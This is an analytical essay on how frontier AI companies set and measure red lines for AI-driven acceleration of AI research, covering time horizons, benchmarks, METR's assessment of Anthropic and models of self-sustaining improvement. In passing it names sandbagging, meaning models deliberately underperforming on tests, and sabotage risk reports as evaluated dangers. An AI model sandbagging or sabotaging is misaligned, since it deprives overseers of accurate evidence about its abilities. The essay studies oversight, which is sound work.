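OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Google leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google says it "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated material risk.

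Anthropic has gone furthest in involving outsiders. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers still only assess a report that the company wrote, which is a weaker power than deciding whether the company may continue.

Self-improvement gets the least outside testing. According to the forum post, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise has a section on independent external testing for each of three kinds of misuse but none in its assessment of AI research.

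Google's framework contains a possible justification. Criminals may try harder than a company's own testers to get dangerous results out of a model, but Google expects nobody to try harder than Google to use one for AI research. Its own experience of using the model is therefore good evidence of what the model can do. That is true, and it is a reason to include internal evidence, but it doesn't explain why only the company should examine that evidence, especially since a finding that the model had crossed the line would be expensive for the company.

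### Task length

The best-known measure of how much work an AI can do alone is the time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results and finds the task length at which that agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the agent itself works.

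Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. This 180-fold increase in two years is a doubling roughly every three months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic gives for the whole field. The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months.

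A time horizon looks like a good indicator for a red line because it is a single number that rises fairly steadily and that an outside body can measure. None of the three companies sets its research threshold in hours, though Anthropic came close in 2024, when it built its autonomy tests around tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that range within two years.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. If that figure doubled every four months, 16 hours in April 2026 would become 64 hours by December. To check a threshold of one month of work, METR would have to find tasks of that length and pay people to do them. By the time it had enough, the models might be capable of longer ones.

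Even a perfectly measured horizon leaves a lot out. A 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work. If a project requires two such tasks to succeed in a row, the agent finishes it a quarter of the time, although it can retry wherever a program can recognise the failure. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, so requiring higher reliability affects the length of the horizon more than its trend. More importantly, the horizon doesn't measure whether a model can choose a task or define success, because someone has already done both. A model might complete month-long tasks reliably and still be poor at deciding which ones a laboratory should take on.

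### Research benchmarks and the training-code test

Benchmarks closer to research have also saturated, meaning that models score about as high as the test allows. That point is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers on file. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A model that can't reproduce existing research is unlikely to do original research, but rerunning someone's code is very different from coming up with the idea for it.

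Anthropic's training-code test has no such ceiling, since code can in principle always get faster. The company runs the test with every new model, and each version of the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, slightly worse than the four times a skilled person achieves. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview reached 52 times.

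Anthropic warns against reading too much into the 52-fold speedup. Its size depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and real training code, which experts have already optimised, leaves much less room for improvement. The comparison between models is sounder, because they all start from the same program. It shows that in under a year Claude went from roughly human level to far beyond it at one part of research, where the goal is fixed and the result can be timed. For a red line, the result is useful mainly as a warning about timing. If a drafter had set the threshold at human level in May 2025, thinking it was a little way off, the next few models would have passed it.

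### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic has also tried to test the missing part, judgement. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

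With only 129 moments, each of these scores has a standard error of about four points, so the rise is probably real but not certain. A more important limitation is that Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, which makes the researcher easy to beat. It ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

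The two results are best read together. If a researcher takes a wrong turn at one moment in ten, a model that has the better idea at 64% of those moments and 20% of the others would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. The model could still be very useful if it recognised when the researcher was about to go wrong, but the test doesn't measure that.

The second set of moments was meant to check whether the judge simply favours other Claude models, and the results are fairly reassuring. However, it can't make up for the fact that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the alternative. A suggestion that sounds better than a known failure might also have failed. A stronger test would carry out both options and compare the results, but it would take much more computing.

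Anthropic responds to doubts about models' judgement by arguing that AI research needs less judgement than people think. It says that transformative ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company also suspects that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. If AI research does need less judgement than people think, tests of execution are a better measure of the danger than their narrow scope suggests, and a threshold that required good judgement would be reached too late.

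### When the tests run out

Most of these tests are better at showing that a model hasn't reached a threshold than that it has. A model that can't fix a bug can't replace a research team, but fixing bugs is only one of the many skills it would need. While models did badly, companies could rely on the scores to rule a threshold out. Once models score near the maximum, the scores can no longer rule it out, and someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

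A low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the testers drew out its full ability, which they don't always manage. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering or try several times. Its original policy had also called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Google's safety margin is an "alert threshold", designed to trigger before a model could reach the critical level between full assessments. Google requires a full assessment before a model's first public release, but its staff may already have been using the model in research for some time by then.

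By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its entry-level researcher threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because the company did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, without needing to prove that it had. The approach works well for a report, which takes relatively little effort, but it would be much harder to persuade a company to halt training on the same basis.

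Companies have turned to evidence from daily work instead. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, and a person would have needed two or three days. These tasks are more realistic than any benchmark, but they change from month to month as staff learn what to hand over, and the success rate relies on a model's judgment.

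Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the company had crossed its threshold, because the poll covers individual output and the threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress. Staff are also not neutral, since their work and shares depend on the next model. A poll is reasonable as one piece of evidence, but it should not decide whether a red line has been crossed.

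### What the companies say their models have reached

Anthropic made its February finding on Opus 4.6 under the old thresholds. In its later account of AI-assisted development, which covers the much stronger Mythos Preview, the company says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Full RSI is harder to reach than the company's current threshold, which AI could meet by doubling the pace of progress while people still choose the direction.

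OpenAI's Critical warning about Astra concerned only hacking. For self-improvement, the High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. OpenAI's automated research intern may or may not meet it. The word "intern" suggests someone more junior than a mid-career engineer, but the system can handle some multi-day tasks and doesn't have to divide its time between researchers. Whether it meets the threshold depends on how much weight one gives to the direction it still needs. Two honest assessors could disagree about this, and the required security would depend on whose judgment was used.

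Google's October 2026 assessment of Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. The following month, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here covers AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links it to the company's faster launch schedule.

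Both statements may be true, though they sound contradictory. New ideas get harder to find, so AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stays about the same. Google would then be relying on its models more and more without approaching its acceleration threshold. The automation threshold is supposed to cover that possibility, but it requires a model to replace an entire team. A company could hand over most of its research, a piece at a time, before it crossed either threshold.

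## Lines set by how much AI speeds up AI progress

Tests of ability measure what a model could contribute to research, but a line can also be based on how fast AI is actually improving. This is measured by the acceleration factor, the pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period, so a factor of 2 means two years' progress in one. Anthropic sets its threshold at 2, and the speed part of OpenAI's Critical threshold is set at 5. Such lines are attractive because much of what people fear from RSI comes from its speed, and because they apply however a company divides the work between staff and agents. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of the factor at Anthropic, based largely on the company's internal data. This estimate is the best evidence so far of how such a line would work in practice.

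### Yardstick, baseline and counterfactual

The usual measure of pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a company's best score rose by 15 points a year in the baseline period and by 30 points in the past year. The speed-up factor is 2. But if the drafter takes the fastest stretch of the earlier period as the baseline, when the score was rising by 20 points a year, the factor is only 1.5.

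Changing the index can have as large an effect. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ, but guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics accounts for more of the movement at the top of Epoch's. If so, a company whose models improved mainly at coding would show more acceleration on Anthropic's index. Todd would watch Anthropic's index because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop.

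A single factor also describes only one shape of curve, a straight line that bends once. Epoch AI compared seven possible trends, from a single straight line to an exponential, when it examined whether capabilities had accelerated. If progress has been speeding up gradually, the factor depends on which dates one compares. Even with a single bend, somebody has to decide where it is, and that choice can change the factor a lot. Anthropic's own estimates from around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 were 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the bend at Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

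None of this shows that AI caused the acceleration. Showing that requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI, and the obvious experiment, comparing work done with and without AI, is getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more software developers were refusing to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the study underestimates the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

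### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead compared Anthropic with its own past. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

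*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked to try unreleased models itself nor was given the chance. METR did get those models' benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them, which let it place unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's index, and the result varied a good deal depending on the analysis.

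| Estimate of the acceleration factor | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Main analysis of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same question under other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence the public cannot see |

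The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

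Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead after the initial jump.

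Readers can't settle such questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since a report that taught rivals how to go faster would defeat the purpose of the exercise. But the public can see only one index and has to take METR's word for the rest, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

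METR disclosed other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. What METR published supports some acceleration fairly well, though the size is uncertain. The stronger claim, that the pace has roughly doubled, depends heavily on trusting METR.

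### What the 80% means

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With the old pace as 1 and the new pace as 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for AI if the overall factor is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

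This assumes that the causes add up, so that removing AI would leave the effects of the others unchanged. In research they are more likely to multiply, since a new employee gets more done with good agents to direct. If we split the doubling by multiplication instead, AI's part is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74, so the choice hardly matters in this case. A larger problem is that a company without AI would probably have hired more engineers and used its computers for other work, and nobody knows how much progress it would have made that way.

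The 80% also describes October 2026, not the whole year, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI's share rose steadily from 40% (a number invented for illustration) to 80%, it would average 60%. AI would then be responsible for about seven of the twelve extra months of progress Anthropic made, not nearly ten.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the output of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates what doubling the pace would require. A model's capabilities come from training compute and from better methods for using it. If methods used to supply half of all progress and only they speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they used to supply two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times.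 Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better methods need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, so making progress on methods 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra then adjusts for a faster company using up its easy ideas sooner, and arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

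Staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is encouraging, but Cotra's range is so wide that many other poll results would also have fit it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier judged even a fourfold uplift very unlikely, if that meant AI was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee fit four hours of work into each hour. Lawmakers who confused an uplift of 12 with an acceleration factor of 2 would set their threshold far from the right level.

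### Other causes that can pass for AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even growth this fast can explain the acceleration only if it was faster than growth in the baseline years, because otherwise the baseline already includes its effect.

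Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments too. The paper models progress in methods as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. AI labour's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

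AI arguably caused the extra computing too, because without productive agents the company would have had less use for it. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they suggest different remedies. If AI labour causes most of the speedup, a limit on agents would slow the company down, but if much of the speedup comes from running more experiments, a limit on research computing would also work. Anthropic dropped a check that might have helped show how it uses its computers. It has since promised more openness about this, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track.

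Hiring can have the same effect. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. Some progress may also have become easier. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of gains from reinforcement learning, where the same research effort produced more improvement than before. A company that found a productive new method would speed up for a while even if its researchers had no AI.

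A drafter could avoid the dispute by limiting the speed of AI progress whatever its cause. A doubled pace gives society less time to respond whether agents or new data centres produced it, and outsiders would not have to trust a company's account of the cause. However, such a line would no longer be specific to RSI, and would apply to any company that raised enough money to speed up that much. A line that depends on the cause targets RSI more closely, but the company knows most about the causes and has a reason to name harmless ones, so it could avoid the limit.

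### Google DeepMind and the Epoch trend

Google DeepMind's results look very different from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the lab found no significant acceleration. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which may partly explain this, since a person has to find time for each one.

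Gemini 4 Argon scored above Google's trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. That could well be right, but no outside body with METR's kind of access has checked it. Attribution matters because anyone who accepted Google's explanation would not count the result towards a line based only on acceleration caused by AI.

Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, gave RSI much more credit in November, and The News International cited Google's faster launch schedule. That schedule is poor evidence of acceleration, because a company that releases twice as many models in the same time progresses no faster if each model is half as large an improvement. The index is meant to detect such cases.

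Epoch's own index has the advantage that no developer controls it. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score of any public model had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same a week later, which makes a measurement fluke less likely, but two models are too few to establish a new trend.

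These results are compatible. Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not, and an index of the best public models combines companies and includes each model only once it is released. A red line would have to rely on either a public index, which obscures each company's progress, or internal indices, which the companies design themselves.

### Why the factor arrives late

An acceleration factor compares two slopes, and establishing a slope takes several models. With a baseline of 15 points a year, a company that doubled its pace would be less than 4 points above its old trend after three months and 7.5 points above it after six. Individual scores are too imprecise to show the smaller gap. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for some well-known models from 2024 and early 2025 are 5 to 13 points wide. By the time the doubling was clear, the company would have made about a year's progress, at the old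 pace, in half a year. At a factor of 5, the gap would show sooner, but the company would still make fifteen months of progress in the first three months.

Research and training time add to the delay. Agents may speed up experiments in January that shape a model whose training ends in June, and the speedup affects the index only through that model's score. Anthropic's trend bends in October 2025, and METR's report came out thirteen months later. METR dated models by when they became available internally, which removes the wait for a public release but not the time the research and training took.

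Saturated benchmarks also tend to hide acceleration, so a steady index is weaker evidence of a steady pace than it appears. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

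Companies could look for earlier signs. OpenAI's November report on research acceleration groups its measures into inputs (such as how much staff use agents), the research process, and outputs (including OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index). Agent use changes long before the index does, but it can rise a lot without affecting progress, so tracking it gives earlier warning and more false alarms.

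### Whether anyone has crossed a speed threshold

Anthropic is the only company for which this is a close question. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the confidential version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

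METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believes it already has.

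According to Cotra, the wording that took effect in July sets the threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic must observe or expect that rate, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research. "Expect" and "plausibly" both make the threshold easier to meet. A company that measures progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate and sees its tools improving every month has good reason to expect 2, and attributing 80% of the speedup to AI is surely plausible.

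METR's choice of baseline weakens the case that the threshold has been crossed. METR compared the past year with an average since March 2024, which includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The threshold refers instead to the fastest sustained rate, and using that higher baseline would lower the factor. The threshold also covers overall capabilities, while METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks. If the rule is read as requiring AI alone to double the pace, the central estimate of about 1.7 falls short. On balance, Cotra's reading seems better, mainly because the company need only expect the doubling, but an honest assessor inside Anthropic could still decline to declare a crossing.

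A numerical threshold has not settled the matter. Anthropic chose the threshold and METR had eleven weeks inside the company, but the result still depends on what "expect" means. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The evidence was far better by November, but the margin of error still extended well above and below the line.

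It is easier to judge whether OpenAI and Google have reached their thresholds. OpenAI's requires a factor of 5 for several months, and even the highest figure METR would have found unsurprising at Anthropic was 3. Google's requires progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and Google says its rate has not changed much. Google would apparently still be below the line if it used Anthropic's wording. But it would be hard to argue that a company moving at about twice its old speed was not moving substantially faster, so Anthropic would have difficulty claiming to be below Google's line.

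## Lines set by the point where improvements sustain themselves

A company that has doubled its pace of progress might stay at the new pace for years, or it might keep speeding up without any more staff or computers. The acceleration factor doesn't show which will happen. Some researchers therefore look instead for the point at which each gain in an AI system's research ability leads to a further gain at least as large. Whether a system has reached this point depends on how hard research has become as well as on how intelligent the system is, so a brilliant system could fall short of it even if a mediocre one would have passed it when research was easier.

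### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the idea as a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease (how many people each infected person infects). If two companies were identical except that a lucky discovery had put one company's AI a point ahead on some scale of research ability, the number would show whether that lead grows or shrinks.

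The company in front has already used some of the easier ideas, so its next improvement takes more work, which tends to help the other company catch up. Suppose each point of ability makes further progress 5% harder. Burtsev calls this rate the frontier hardness, σ.

Better AI also does better research, which makes the lead grow. Suppose each extra point could raise research productivity by 8%. This is the recursive gain, a. Some of this gain is lost because ideas wait for review, fail tests or never reach the next model. The fraction that remains is the operational closure, χ. If χ is 0.75, the realised gain is 6%.

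The gain also arrives late, since a company has to build an improvement into a working system before that system can help with research. If v is the ordinary pace of progress, the lead changes as follows:

change in the lead = v × (χ × a × the lead one delay ago − σ × the lead now)

A constant lead requires the two terms to be equal, so χ × a must equal σ. The reproduction number R is the ratio between them:

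R = χ × a ÷ σ = 0.75 × 8% ÷ 5% = 1.2

If only half the potential gain reached the next model, R would be 0.8, even though the AI would be just as capable. Slow human review could therefore keep a company's R below 1 even with a very strong model.

The pace v has no effect on R. A company that doubles its research spending meets harder problems twice as fast, but it also benefits from better AI twice as fast. In this basic model, a rich company can make rapid progress with R below 1, while a slower company is already above 1. This is the main difference from a speed limit, which would restrict the rich company first.

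### Ten rounds at 0.8 and at 1.2

In the simplest case, research is so fast that the delay is the main limit on the loop. Each round then multiplies the lead by R.

| Round | Lead if R = 0.8 | Lead if R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |

When R is 0.8, the effect of the discovery has almost disappeared after ten rounds, and when R is 1.2, it has grown sixfold. Slower research makes the difference much harder to see. If the company with R = 1.2 normally gains 15 points a year and each improvement takes six months to feed back, its lead grows by only about 11% a year. Nobody would notice that in a benchmark score, so a company could cross the line long before its progress looked unusual.

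Staying below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either. In one of Burtsev's scenarios without any feedback, AI matches people across a broad range of tasks after 24 years and becomes superintelligent after 96. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years sooner. With the strongest feedback, AI reaches both milestones within five years, less than six months apart. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate the model, and no data yet support any of them, so the dates are not forecasts. But they show that a line at 1 would permit a lot of acceleration.

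### Harder research and shared discoveries

R can also fall again. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has limited room for improvement, and that research becomes twice as hard when half the remaining room is gone. A company with an R of 1.2 would then drop to 0.6 if its feedback stayed the same. A new approach would open up more room and could push R back above 1, so anyone drafting a red line would have to decide whether a fall below 1 was enough to end the response.

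Companies also learn from each other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 points for every point the other is ahead. If both start one point ahead of where they would otherwise have been, both are 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 points ahead after one round. Together they are past the line, although neither would be on its own. For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue in place of R.

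In one scenario, three developers that are each below 1 but share a lot get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. A group of secretive companies that put in more research effort takes 6.1 years. The parameters are again invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and a regulator who tested each company separately would miss it. The scenario also gives some support to Anthropic's redactions in METR's report.

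### Generation time

R is the growth per generation, so the growth per year also depends on how long a generation lasts. At an R of 1.2, an original lead of one point would grow in a year to 1.44 points with six-month generations, 8.9 with one-month generations and about 13,000 with one-week generations, though research would surely get harder long before the lead reached 13,000. At an R of 0.8, shorter generations only make the lead disappear sooner. A waiting period would lengthen each generation, but in this model it would not by itself bring R below 1.

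Ord examines the most extreme possibility, growth without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Many models of RSI treat improvement as continuous and make its speed proportional to ability raised to some power. Growth is exponential if that power is 1, and ability reaches infinity on a particular date if the power is any higher. Ord objects that a real feedback loop moves in steps, because somebody has to finish a better system before it can help build the next.

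When improvement comes in discrete steps, a singularity requires that ability eventually pass every finite level and that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord calls the second requirement the Zeno condition. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

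A singularity requires more than generations getting shorter. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation improves. If they shrink slightly faster than that, even tiny improvements can produce a singularity, provided the improvements add up without limit. If generations can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period, which rules out a singularity.

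Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each generation. Loops that improve the software around a model can take seconds, but they leave the model unchanged and would probably run out of gains quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortens the generations, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

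The argument against a singularity is convincing, but it has little bearing on safety. As Ord points out, even a tenfold speedup would pack a decade of progress into each year. A red line at unlimited growth would be useless because the danger comes far earlier. Ord's more practical suggestion is to make companies report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Such reporting would need only dated records, whereas calculating R requires estimates of three quantities that nobody has measured directly.

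### Returns to software research

Economists have studied a related threshold for longer. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a feedback loop driven by software improvements alone. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

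Whether improvements sustain themselves depends on whether those researchers can produce the next doubling before ideas get too hard to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to produce the next one, and progress accelerates. The measure usually assumes that AI already does all the research, so a value above 1 describes what could happen after full automation and doesn't mean the loop is sustaining itself today.

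*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
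| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. If r were 0.83, progress would gradually slow down.

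Tadepalli also criticises the usual models for treating all research labour as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If capability doesn't grow, the tasks left to humans limit progress. Efficiency must grow too, because otherwise the company spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. The loop sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. This can happen before AI does every task, if the human share shrinks quickly.

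The efficiency return, shown in the table, is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only cover the range of the published evidence. The capability figure may well be too high. It is based on METR's time horizons, which leave out the work of choosing tasks, and it assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people.

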